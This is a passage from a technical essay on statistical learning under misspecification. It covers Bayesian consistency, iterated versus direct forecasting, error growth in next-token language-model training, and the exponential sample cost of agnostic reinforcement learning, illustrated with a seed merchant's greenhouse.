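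The weak point is the claim that the slowest terms dominate. For any record, there is a hypothesis under which that exact record was certain to occur and will repeat forever. This hypothesis fits the past perfectly but is nearly always useless for predicting the future. If the true process produces 2/3 of a bit of surprise per day, a 1000-day record has probability about $2^{-667}$, so a hypothesis that gives it probability 1 will outweigh the reasonable ones unless its prior weight is about that small or smaller.

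Shalizi rules this out with conditions on the prior. They require a growing sequence of "good" sets of hypotheses, with average losses converging uniformly on each set. The prior weight outside the good set for day $t$ must shrink exponentially in $t$, at a rate above $2h_{\min}$. The good sets must also come to include hypotheses as good as any in the class, and each set's losses must have nearly settled by the day it comes into use. Shalizi calls this last condition "frankly annoying" because it is awkward to check.

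These conditions involve the true process as well as the prior, since $h_{\min}$ depends on how wrong the hypotheses are. A prior may satisfy them for one process and violate them for another, so the learner cannot tell from the prior alone whether they hold. The theorem is consistent with Ryabko's result because it requires the prior to suit the true process, even though that process may lie outside Shalizi's class.

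Shalizi also states a bound, in terms of $h_{\min}$ alone, on the error of each day's forecast. The proof assumes that a hypothesis's average loss bounds its error on every day. That step fails, because a hypothesis that is badly wrong one day in a hundred can have a low average loss. The guarantee for the average loss doesn't depend on this step.

### The even process

Shalizi's example is a process that no Markov chain describes exactly. We can picture it as a greenhouse heater controlled by morning tosses of a fair coin. On tails, the heater stays off that day and the next toss is the following morning. On heads, the heater runs for two days before the next toss. The heater can be off for any number of days in a row, but it always runs for an even number, so Shalizi calls this the even process.

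Each toss determines one day or two with equal probability, for an average of 1.5 days, so there is 2/3 of a toss per day. The entropy rate, which is the average surprise left for someone who knows the process and its past, is therefore 2/3 of a bit per day.

The merchant sees only whether the heater is on or off, and considers Markov chains of order $k$, whose forecasts depend only on the last $k$ days. The heater is on for 2/3 of days, so the best forecast at order 0 is a 2/3 chance of "on". At order 1, the best forecast after an "off" day is 1/2, because the controller is then always free. An "on" day is equally likely to be the first or second of its pair. Another "on" is certain after a first day and has probability 1/2 after a second, so the best forecast after an "on" day is 3/4. At order 2, "off, on" must be followed by another "on", and the best forecast after "on, on" is 2/3.

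| Order | Best probability of "on" | Loss in bits per day | Excess over 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| 1 | 1/2 after off, 3/4 after on | 0.874 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 1/2 after off, 1 after off–on, 2/3 after on–on | 0.793 | 0.126 |

The last column is the divergence rate $h$. It falls as the memory grows, because a chain with $k$ days of memory has excess loss only when the heater was on for all of the last $k$ days. If the window includes an "off" day, the merchant can count forward from it. The excess halves with every two extra days of memory and is about 0.008 bits at order 10.

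If the merchant caps the order at 1, the posterior concentrates on the chain with probabilities 1/2 and 3/4. With a standard prior, this happens because the posterior follows the observed shares of "on" days after each kind of day, and those shares converge to 1/2 and 3/4. The best chain of order 0 has a log loss 0.044 bits a day higher, so after 1000 days its likelihood is lower by a factor of about $10^{13}$.

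This chain is the best of its class, but after an "off" day it gives probability 1/8 to "on, then off", which never happens. Its expected loss on a forecast of the next $\ell$ days as a whole is $0.208\,\ell$ bits, so from 14 days onward Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on the total variation distance from the truth. Shalizi's theorem controls the average loss over next-day forecasts, though Kosoy counted it as a result about long-term forecasting.

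With no cap on the order, $h_{\min}$ is zero but no chain attains it, so the posterior never settles on one chain and keeps moving to chains of higher order. The mixture's average loss still approaches that of the true process. But Shalizi allows only chains with strictly positive probabilities, so the merchant will always give some probability to the heater running for a single day.

### A world that changes once

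A stationary process is *ergodic* if its histories do not divide into groups, each with positive probability, that behave differently in the long run. Suppose a supplier tosses a coin once and then sends the merchant either an 80% variety or a 20% variety forever. This process is stationary but not ergodic, because no single history shows both varieties. If a process is stationary and ergodic, asymptotic equipartition holds for every Markov chain in Shalizi's example. The theorem can also apply to the supplier's process, because it lets the divergence rates depend on which variety was sent. Its conclusions then hold for each variety separately.

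A change partway through causes more trouble. Suppose 80% of seeds germinate for 1000 days, and then a fungus permanently infects the soil and only 20% germinate. The average losses still converge eventually, so the theorem can apply, but their limits depend only on what happens after the fungus arrives. If the merchant uses the 0.8 and 0.2 models, the odds in favor of the 0.8 model rise by 1.2 bits a day for 1000 days, to about $2^{1200}$ to 1. After the change they fall at the same rate, so for most of the next 1000 days the merchant will confidently forecast 80% germination while only 20% of seeds germinate. This is consistent with the theorem, because a finite delay doesn't affect a long-run average.

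Until the fungus arrives, the record contains no evidence about it, so a low average loss on past data can't show how accurate forecasts that reach beyond the change will be. If changes keep coming and each period lasts twice as long as the one before, the averages never converge and the theorem does not apply. The theorem assumes somewhat less than the ergodicity that worried Kosoy, but it does require past performance to be a guide to the future. Shalizi finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed otherwise.

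### When Bayesian updating goes wrong

Even with independent data, the posterior can put most of its weight on bad models for a long time before it concentrates on the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) demonstrated this with ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, the input $X$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome $Y$ is pure noise centered at zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The learner considers polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes the same amount of noise at every $X$.

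The noise assumption is false, but the right curve, $Y=0$, is in the simplest model, which has substantial prior weight. The posterior still moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which fit the noise, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the right curve and should help. In a similar experiment with 50 input variables, of which only four matter, the squared error averaged over the first 100 points was about three times the best achievable. With 100 variables, recovery took much longer. The same Bayesian methods did very well when the noise assumption was true.

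The mixture's usual guarantee, that its average log-loss is at most slightly above the best model's, still holds in these experiments. For independent data, this guarantee goes back to Andrew Barron. The mixture even beats the best single model on log-loss, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. It combines many wiggly curves that nearly agree at $X=0$ and disagree elsewhere, so its forecasts are narrow at zero and wide everywhere else. That matches the true pattern of noise better than any one model can. But each curve is poor, and so is their average, which determines the mixture's squared error.

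Misspecification is dangerous in this way if some mixture of the models is closer to the truth than any single model. Grünwald and van Ommen call such misspecification "bad", as opposed to "benign". They did not prove that the posterior stays wrong forever, although Grünwald and John Langford had proved that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem. In the experiments with finitely many variables, the posterior did recover, so the results don't conflict with theorems about the limit.

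Their repair, SafeBayes, makes the learner more cautious by raising each likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. To choose $\eta$, it tries several values, running through the data in order for each. At every point it computes the expected log-loss of a single model drawn from the current posterior, then keeps the $\eta$ with the lowest total. Scoring the mixture instead would reward hypercompression and favour values near 1. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose about 0.4 and found a nearly flat curve. In the experiments with many variables, it needed about twice as much data as when the model was correct, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information.

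These results are mostly experimental. The earlier convergence proof for SafeBayes assumes that the ratio between any two models' likelihoods is bounded, which is not true for regression with Gaussian noise. Grünwald and van Ommen also acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot handle some misspecification problems.

### Slower updating and the best mixture

SafeBayes tries to find the best single model. If a mixture is closer to the truth, a forecaster might prefer to find the mixture. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, showed that a simple rule does this. After the $n$th observation the learner moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

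$$\text{new belief}=(1-\gamma_n)\times\text{old belief}+\gamma_n\times\text{Bayesian update}.$$

The weights $\gamma_n$ must shrink, but not so fast that learning stops, and $\gamma_n=1/n$ works. The data must be independent, there must be finitely many models and possible outcomes, and every model must give every outcome positive probability. Under these conditions, the learner's forecast converges to the forecast of the mixture of models closest to the truth in KL divergence.

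For the merchant's 0.8 and 0.2 models, the best mixture puts weight 2/3 on the first, which gives the true probability of 0.6. From that weight, a Bayesian update raises the weight on the first model to 0.89 after a germination and lowers it to 0.33 after a failure. Since 60% of seeds germinate, the average updated weight is still 2/3. From a weight of 0.99, the average updated weight is about 0.983, so a learner that moves only a small part of the way toward each Bayesian update drifts back down. Full Bayesian updating instead multiplies the odds on the first model by 4 after each germination and divides them by 4 after each failure. Because germinations are more frequent, the weight on the first model approaches 1. Raising the likelihoods to a power $\eta > 0$ leads to the same result, since the log odds still rise by an average of $0.4\eta$ bits per seed.

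Slow updating can be a disadvantage when the merchant wants to identify a seed variety rather than forecast germination. Suppose a packet contains either variety A or variety B, and the merchant believes that A germinates 90% of the time and B 10%. The packet contains A, whose true rate is 2/3. A Bayesian becomes certain of A, but the slow updater's probability for A settles at 17/24, about 71%. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and if $\gamma$ stays constant, the belief keeps fluctuating around the best mixture.

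### Mixing, discrepancy and universal learning

Outside the Bayesian tradition, the usual regularity assumption is *mixing*, meaning that the past and the distant future are nearly independent. For a gap of $a$ days, the coefficient $\beta(a)$ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of what comes before and after the gap and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. A process is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(a)$ goes to zero as $a$ grows. If the process is also stationary, empirical risk minimization still comes close to the best rule in the class. This guarantee is agnostic and holds for finite samples. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, trace the first bounds under mixing for classes of finite VC dimension to Bin Yu in 1994.

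Dependence between days reduces the effective sample size. The standard proof divides the record into blocks and uses every other one, treating them as independent. If the merchant has ten years of daily records and needs blocks of 30 days, the proof uses only about 61 blocks. For 1000 rules, the earlier bound then allows an excess error of 0.59, compared with 0.08 if all the days were independent. For forecasts a year ahead, the blocks have to be longer than a year, leaving at most five.

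Kuznetsov and Mohri object that mixing is hard to verify and often false. Some simple autoregressive processes do not mix, and a Markov chain is not even stationary unless it starts in equilibrium. Mixing is also defined without reference to the rules the learner is choosing among, and changes in the process may not affect some of those rules.

They replace both assumptions with a measured quantity. The learner gives each past day a weight $q_t$, with the weights adding up to 1. The *discrepancy* is the largest amount, over all rules in the class, by which a rule's expected loss tomorrow exceeds the weighted average of its expected losses on past days, each given the history up to that point. For $N$ rules and 0–1 loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule satisfies

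$$\text{expected loss tomorrow}\ \le\ \text{weighted past loss}+\text{discrepancy}+\sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)\textstyle\sum_t q_t^2}\,.$$

Suppose the fungus arrived after 9000 days and the merchant now has another 1000 days of records. With equal weights on all 10,000 days, the last term is 0.04, but the discrepancy is 0.54. This is because "always predict germination" has an average past loss of 0.26 and an expected loss tomorrow of 0.80. If the merchant puts all the weight on the last 1000 days, the discrepancy falls to zero and the last term rises to 0.14. So a learner can recover from a single change by discarding old data, which the Bayesian with two fixed models could not do.

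The bound is weak if the discrepancy is large, and the learner cannot compute the discrepancy directly because it cannot observe tomorrow's expected loss. Kuznetsov and Mohri show how to estimate the discrepancy from data under additional assumptions.

Steve Hanneke's theory of universal learning assumes much less about the inputs but more about the outcomes. In its basic form, some fixed function of the input determines each outcome exactly, and the learner's long-run average loss must go to zero whatever that function is. For learners that keep adapting as new inputs arrive, this is possible exactly when, for any sequence of regions that shrinks to nothing, the long-run share of inputs that fall in them also shrinks to zero. Roughly, the inputs must not keep moving into new regions. Independent and stationary inputs both meet this condition. The date does not, because it never repeats,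 and an arbitrary function's values on past dates give no information about its value on the next one. A single learning rule succeeds on every input process for which success is possible, but with no guaranteed rate of convergence. Since the class contains every function, the guarantee is realizable rather than agnostic.

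## How do errors grow when a one-step model is run many steps ahead?

Most of the guarantees for regular processes cover only the next result. To predict a more distant one, a forecaster can run a one-step model repeatedly, feeding each prediction back in as the next input (an *iterated* forecast), or fit a model to the distant result itself (a *direct* forecast). If the class contains the true process, the two forecasts agree once there is enough data. Otherwise the iterated forecast can be much worse, however much data there is.

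### Two plots

Suppose the merchant grows seed on two plots in alternate seasons, and sows each plot with seed saved from its own last crop. Let $x_t$ be the amount by which the yield in season $t$ differs from the average. A good crop on one plot makes the next crop on that plot better, so

$$x_t=0.8\,x_{t-2}+w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of $x_t$ is then $\sigma^2/(1-0.64)$, or $2.78\,\sigma^2$.

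The merchant doesn't know about the two-season cycle and considers only one-lag models, which multiply the latest yield by some number $g$. Neighbouring seasons use different plots, so their yields are unrelated and the best one-step coefficient is $g=0$. The iterated two-step forecast, $g^2x_t$, is then also 0, and its expected squared error is the full variance of the yields, $2.78\,\sigma^2$. If the merchant instead uses the same kind of model but fits $x_{t+2}$ directly to $x_t$, the best coefficient is 0.8 and the error is $\sigma^2$, the least that any forecast can achieve.

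The class of two-lag models contains the true process. Its best one-step forecast is $0.8\,x_{t-1}$, and running it twice gives $0.8\,x_t$, the same as the direct two-step forecast.

The advantage of the direct forecast shrinks at longer horizons, because the latest yield predicts later ones less and less well. The direct forecast's error is $1.64\,\sigma^2$ at four seasons and $2.48\,\sigma^2$ at ten, by which point it is not much better than predicting the average.

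### When feedback makes things worse

In that example the iterated forecast only misses a pattern. In other cases it does harm. Suppose a model turns a gap of size $e$ between two inputs into a gap of at most $Le$ between its outputs, and errs by at most $\varepsilon$ on any true input. If its prediction is off by $e_h$ after $h$ steps, then

$$e_{h+1}\le L\,e_h+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_H\le\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

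*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives essentially this bound. For a temperature model with $\varepsilon=0.1$ degrees and $L=1.1$, the error after 30 days could reach 16 degrees. With $L=0.9$ it never exceeds 1 degree, because each step shrinks the existing error by at least 10% and adds at most 0.1 degrees.

A statistical guarantee usually limits only the average error on inputs like those in the training data. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* points out that a model's own errors change the distribution of its later inputs, so a guarantee for independent examples no longer applies. The paper also trains the model on its own predictions, using the recorded data to correct them. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a model for agents that takes a whole sequence of actions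 and directly predicts the result.

Misspecification can also make the fitted model too persistent. *Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares iterated and direct forecasts for linear systems. Its 2026 extension, *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, includes an example that we can picture as soil moisture above an unseen water table. Each day both quantities keep 90% of their deviation from normal, and the water table's deviation is added to the soil's. The merchant sees only a noisy moisture reading. A high reading usually means that the water table is high and still feeding the soil, so the best one-day coefficient is 0.99. An iterated forecast applies this coefficient at every step, so the predicted deviation shrinks by only 1% a day, indefinitely.

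For this system, the best achievable squared errors, as multiples of the variance of the readings, are:

| Days ahead | Direct | Iterated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 1.31 |

Always predicting the average would score 1. At 20 days, the merchant would therefore do better to ignore the gauge than to iterate the best one-day model. (The gap closes again at very long horizons, when even $0.99^h$ is close to zero.)

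### When is direct fitting worth it?

Direct fitting has a price, which is clearest when the class is right. Suppose $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+w_{t+1}$ and the merchant estimates the model from $n$ observations. The formulas of Somalwar and colleagues imply that the two-step forecast's squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by about

$$\frac{4a^2\sigma^2}{n}\ \ \text{(iterated)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(1+3a^2)\,\sigma^2}{n}\ \ \text{(direct)}.$$

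For $a=0.5$ the direct forecast needs 75% more data for the same accuracy, because each of its training targets contains two days of noise instead of one. For $a=0.9$ it needs only 6% more. A direct forecaster also fits a separate model for every horizon, so the total work of fitting grows with the number of steps.

A compromise is to keep the one-step model but choose its coefficient to minimize the error over all the steps. Somalwar and colleagues prove that this method ranks between ordinary one-step fitting and direct fitting in two settings. With the right class and plenty of data, one-step fitting is the most efficient and direct fitting the least. When the system is only partly observed, direct fitting leaves the least error with unlimited data and one-step fitting the most. In the two-plot example, the total error over one and two seasons is $5.56\,\sigma^2$ for the iterated forecast,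 $5.31\,\sigma^2$ for the compromise and $3.78\,\sigma^2$ for direct fitting. The compromise gains little because it uses a single $g$ for both forecasts, and the one-season error is smallest at $g=0$ while the two-season error is smallest at $g^2=0.8$. The theorems cover linear systems, but simulations of one nonlinear system, with 300 observations and horizons from 5 to 25, gave the same two orderings.

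Economists have compared the methods on real data, where some misspecification is almost certain. In *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) used 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002 and made each forecast using only earlier data. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, especially when the models could use many lags, and their advantage grew with the horizon.

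That result seems to count against direct fitting, but the two-plot example suggests an explanation. One extra lag removed the misspecification there, and models with many lags may be close enough to the truth that estimation error matters more than misspecification. Forty-four years of data contain only 22 separate two-year periods, which provide little independent evidence for fitting a direct two-year forecast. In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann similarly concluded from theory and simulations that iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, while direct ones may do better if the model gets the dynamics wrong. A forecaster who doesn't know how wrong the model class is therefore can't tell in advance which method to use.

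### Models that write one token at a time

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives a probability to each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a sequence $u_1,\dots,u_H$ is the product of the one-step probabilities, and training chooses the model that gives the recorded sequences the highest probability. The model predicts one step at a time because there are far too many possible sequences of, say, 100 tokens to fit a separate probability to each.

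We now need a measure of how far apart two distributions over whole sequences are. The squared Hellinger distance is

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_u\bigl(\sqrt{P(u)}-\sqrt{Q(u)}\bigr)^2 .$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no sequence is possible under both. If a grader gives each sequence a mark between 0 and 1, the average marks under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $D_H$.

In the realizable setting, the error bound for this measure does not grow with sequence length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra. With $N$ models, one of them true, and $n$ training sequences, ordinary next-token training reaches a squared distance of at most $2\ln(N/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $N=1000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=10{,}000$, the average mark is within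 0.045 of the true one for sequences of ten tokens or ten thousand.

Without realizability, Rohatgi and colleagues ask for a guarantee of the form

$$D_H^2(\hat P,P^*)\ \le\ C\cdot\min_{P\in\mathcal F}D_H^2(P,P^*)+\text{estimation error},$$

where $P^*$ is the truth, $\hat P$ is the learner's model and $\mathcal F$ is the class. The agnostic goal for classification had $C=1$. Here the question is whether $C$ must grow with the length $H$.

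For next-token training it does, and an example adapted from their proof shows why. The merchant's clerk answers every letter with one of two stock replies of 100 words, which differ at every word. Complaints, which are 0.1% of letters, get an apology, and all other letters get a thank-you note. Two models are available:

- Model A is right except on complaints, where it gives each word of the apology a probability of only 1/10.
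- Model B is right except on letters from abroad, which are 23% of the total. There it gets the first word of the thank-you note wrong one time in five.

Model A sends a wrong reply to 0.1% of letters and Model B to 4.6%. But Model A's excess log-loss on a 100-word apology is $\log_2 10$ bits per word, or 332 bits in total, so its average excess log-loss is 0.33 bits per letter, compared with 0.07 for Model B. Given enough letters, next-token training therefore selects Model B, even though it sends 46 times as many wrong replies.

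Rohatgi and colleagues show that if no model in the class understates a token's probability by more than a factor of $W$, next-token training achieves a $C$ of order $H\ln W/\delta$. Fitting several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them removes the factor of $1/\delta$. If some model gives probability zero to a token that can occur, $W$ is infinite and there may be no finite $C$.

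They also prove that no method that learns token by token can guarantee an error amplification factor below order $H$ in the worst case, whatever loss it uses. This theorem is weak evidence of practical trouble, because the best model's squared distance from the truth in its construction is $2^{-H}$. For 100 tokens that is about $10^{-30}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The example of the clerk's letters shows errors of a realistic size, but only for particular losses.

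The $\rho$-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé, avoids the problem by comparing models in pairs on whole sequences and limiting how much any one sequence can count. An apology then counts against Model A by at most 1 instead of 332 bits, and the method correctly selects Model A. Its $C$ does not grow with sequence length. But it requires a search for the model whose strongest rival beats it by the least, which is impractical for a large class.

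Some of that difficulty is probably unavoidable. Rohatgi and colleagues study models whose next-token probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can hold $C$ to a constant for these models if it is hard to recover a secret string of bits from noisy parity checks, a problem related to Learning With Errors. Their lower bound grows more slowly than any power of $H$, so it does not rule out an efficient method with $C=\sqrt H$. For sequences of zeros and ones, they reduce $C$ to order $H/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens at once, much as a direct forecaster skips the intermediate steps. The running time is polynomial for any fixed $K$ but rises steeply as $K$ grows.

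### The same problem measured in KL divergence

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of $H$ comes from the choice of distance. They measure error by the KL divergence between whole sequences, or joint KL, which obeys an exact chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{u_{<h}\sim P^*}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P^*(\cdot\mid u_{<h})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid u_{<h})\bigr).$$

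Here $u_{<h}$ is the text before token $h$, drawn from the true distribution. The rule holds because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Next-token training minimizes an estimate of the right-hand side, which equals the joint KL, so nothing is lost in going from single steps to whole sequences.

Squared Hellinger distance has no such rule. The sum of its one-step values can be up to $H$ times the value for the whole sequence, because the squared distance between sequences cannot exceed 2, while the sum can grow with the number of steps. On a complaint, Model A's squared distance is about 1.37 at each word, or 137 in total, although the squared distance between the two distributions over whole replies is only 2. Averaged over all letters, the sums are 0.137 for Model A and 0.049 for Model B, so a learner that minimized this sum would also choose Model B.

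Suppose the class uses the same one-step model at every position and contains $N$ such models, and let $G=\ln W$. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, next-token training achieves

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,\hat P)\ \le\ C\min_{P\in\mathcal F}\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)+C'\,\frac{(HG+1)\ln(N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $C$ and $C'$ do not depend on $H$. The length now appears in the estimation error, which more data can reduce. To keep that term fixed, a learner needs a number of training sequences proportional to their length.

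The factor $C$ cannot be exactly 1 if the estimation error shrinks like $1/n$. Xu and colleagues show this with a model class of two coins, one landing heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. The true coin is so close to fair that $n$ tosses are too few to tell which way it leans, so an extra error of order $H/\sqrt n$ remains with constant probability. This is the extra error of agnostic learning from independent examples, multiplied by the length $H$.

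They also prove that estimation error must grow linearly in $H$ when every position has its own model, which is unsurprising because the learner then has $H$ separate models to choose. When all positions share one model, they argue for the same growth but don't prove it. Their argument lets the truth vary from one position to the next, which puts the truth outside the class, so their lower bound may include approximation error.

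A simpler example supports this conclusion. Suppose two shared models agree except after a rare opening token that occurs once in $n$ sequences. There is a 37% chance that the training data never contain this token, in which case the learner has to guess between the models. A wrong guess adds a fixed loss at each of the remaining $H-1$ tokens, so the expected loss is of order $H/n$. A learner allowed to output a mixture of the two models would lose at most 1 bit after the rare opening, because the mixture shifts its weight toward the model that predicts better as the sequence unfolds.

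### What a constant factor leaves open

The constant $C$ does not help a merchant who cares how many customers get the right reply. Model B is the better of the two models by joint KL, so choosing it meets the guarantee with a factor of 1, but it sends 46 times as many wrong replies as the other model. Joint KL is the right measure for someone who wants to compress the replies, because it counts wasted bits. For the merchant, though, a wrong reply is equally bad however improbable it was.

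The two papers' results also fit together more closely than the contrast between $H$ and a constant suggests. An inequality that Rohatgi and colleagues use in an appendix, applied to whole sequences, gives

$$D_H^2(P^*,P)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)\ \le\ (2+H\ln W)\,D_H^2(P^*,P),$$

with KL in natural units. A constant factor in joint KL therefore becomes a factor of order $H\ln W$ in squared Hellinger distance, the same as in the direct analysis. Changing the measure moves the dependence on length into the error of the best model.

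The bound on $W$ excludes some models that are almost perfect by Hellinger distance. For example, an otherwise accurate model that gives probability zero to something that happens once in a million sequences has infinite joint KL. Models that compute probabilities from bounded scores satisfy the assumption, but $W$ may be large.

Even when $W$ is small, the best joint KL in the class can grow with $H$, and Xu and colleagues say it typically does. For the greenhouse heater that always runs for an even number of days, the best one-day-memory chain never understates a probability by more than a factor of 2, so the theorem applies. But the chain's daily loss adds up to a joint KL of about 21 bits over 100 days, and the theorem guarantees only a constant multiple of that.

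## Why is the agnostic goal harder when actions shape the data?

A merchant who forecasts germination sees the same data whatever the forecasts are, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it took. Because it doesn't see what other actions would have led to, the amount of data it needs for an agnostic guarantee grows exponentially with the horizon. If the environment also responds to its actions, the agent can have no regret in the usual sense and still do badly. And if mistakes can't be undone, no learner can be sure of matching the best policy in hindsight, even in the realizable setting.

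### One episode scores few policies

In classification, the merchant could use each sowing to test every threshold. Now suppose the merchant runs a greenhouse in ten-day seasons, decides each morning whether to heat it, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the season. There are a million policies to choose from. A season run under one policy is also evidence about any other policy that would have made the same ten choices. But once two policies disagree, the rest of the season's data comes from greenhouse conditions that the second policy might never have produced.

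The merchant could test each policy separately. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, about 875 seasons per policy are enough to estimate all the values to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, or 875 million seasons in total. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, treated this method as a "straw man" and looked for ways to use each season to evaluate many policies.

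One method is for the merchant to choose each day's action by tossing a coin. Any given deterministic policy would make the same ten choices in about one season in a thousand, and such a season is as good evidence about the policy as one run under it. The merchant can therefore run random seasons first and decide afterwards which policies each one is evidence about.

Importance sampling is a closely related estimator. Suppose there are $A$ actions and $H$ steps, and the learner runs $n$ episodes with uniformly random actions, collecting total rewards $R_1,\dots,R_n$. Its estimate of the value of a deterministic policy $\pi$ is

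$$\hat V^{\pi}=\frac{A^H}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\pi\text{ agrees with every action in episode }i\}\,R_i .$$

This is right on average because the probability of an episode is the product of the environment's part, which covers the starting state, transitions and rewards, and the learner's part, which covers the actions. Under $\pi$ the learner's part is 1 if the policy agrees with every action in the episode and 0 otherwise, while under random actions it is always $A^{-H}$. The environment's part is the same in both cases, so multiplying by $A^H$ corrects for the difference exactly. The correction doesn't require knowing the environment's part, which is why the method is agnostic. Exp3 makes the same correction when it divides a reward by the probability of the chosen action, but for one choice instead of $H$.

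The trouble is the variance. An episode contributes $A^HR_i$ with probability $A^{-H}$ and otherwise nothing, so its mean square can be as large as $A^{-H}\cdot A^{2H}=A^H$. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class $\Pi$, the learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{A^H\ln|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With a horizon of 1, this is the number of rounds that Exp4 needs to bring its average regret down to $\varepsilon$. With two actions and 50 steps, $A^H$ alone is about $10^{15}$.

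Kearns and colleagues show that, with two actions, $2^{H+3}\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ random episodes are enough to estimate the value of every policy to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the merchant's million policies, that is about 14 million seasons, compared with 875 million for testing each policy separately. With only a thousand policies, separate testing would take fewer seasons, about 530,000 compared with 8.7 million.

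The bound does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. It holds even if the class contains no optimal policy and the learner cannot see the true state of the environment. For infinite classes, the VC dimension plays the role of $\ln|\Pi|$, as it did in classification. This is an agnostic guarantee for reinforcement learning, and it appeared at least ten years before Kosoy commented that she knew of none. Its weakness is that the bound depends exponentially on the horizon.

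The other method in the 1999 paper needs a simulator that can try both actions from the same state. The merchant simulates heating and not heating on the first day, then both choices from each resulting state, and so on, building a tree of possible seasons. Every policy follows one path through the tree, so the merchant can use each tree to score every policy, and the number of trees needed is on the order of $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, as in classification. But each tree has about $2^H$ nodes. The merchant can instead improve one policy step by step, simulating only the branches that the search visits, so the work per step is linear in $H$, but this search may stop at a policy that is only locally the best.

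### The combination lock

In general, no method can avoid needing exponentially many trials. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) proved this with a construction like a combination lock. In the greenhouse version, the crop succeeds with probability 0.6 if the merchant follows a secret heating schedule every day of the season, and with probability 0.5 after even one departure. The merchant sees only the date until the season ends, and so cannot tell a schedule that is right on nine days out of ten from one that is wrong every day.

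Each schedule is then like one arm of a slot machine with $A^H$ arms. It takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials to distinguish an arm that pays $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ from one that pays $\tfrac12$, and trials of one arm give no information about the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that for any learner limited to $A^H/(72\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, there is a lock on which it fails at least a third of the time. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two actions, that limit is about 1,400 seasons if each lasts ten days, and $1.6\times10^{15}$ if each lasts fifty.

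The learner needs exponentially many tries in the lock even though policy realizability holds, since the class of all schedules contains the right one. Realizability reduced the number of examples needed in classification from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$, but in the lock, knowing that one of the policies is optimal doesn't help the learner find it.

Stronger forms of realizability can help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider a learner whose class of value functions contains the $Q$-function of the optimal policy. This is not enough if the functions may depend on the whole history. But if the optimal values depend only on the current observation and the transitions are deterministic, their algorithm needs a number of episodes polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions and the number of hidden states. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement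 Learning Statistically Tractable?*, object that this kind of assumption rarely holds in practice and that even mild violations can ruin the guarantees.

The lock would also be easy if the merchant could see each evening whether the schedule had been right so far. The merchant could then find the right action for the first day, then for the second, and so on. To make a lock hard when all states are visible, we can give every sequence of actions its own state, so that the state reveals only what the merchant has already done. The number of states then grows like $A^H$ too. Jia and colleagues credit Krishnamurthy and colleagues with the general result that, for some policy class, the number of episodes must be at least of order

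$$\frac{\min\bigl(A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ SA\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. Li describes it as the counterpart of the "no free lunch" theorems of statistical learning, and it holds even if the learner has a generative model, meaning a simulator that it can start from any state.

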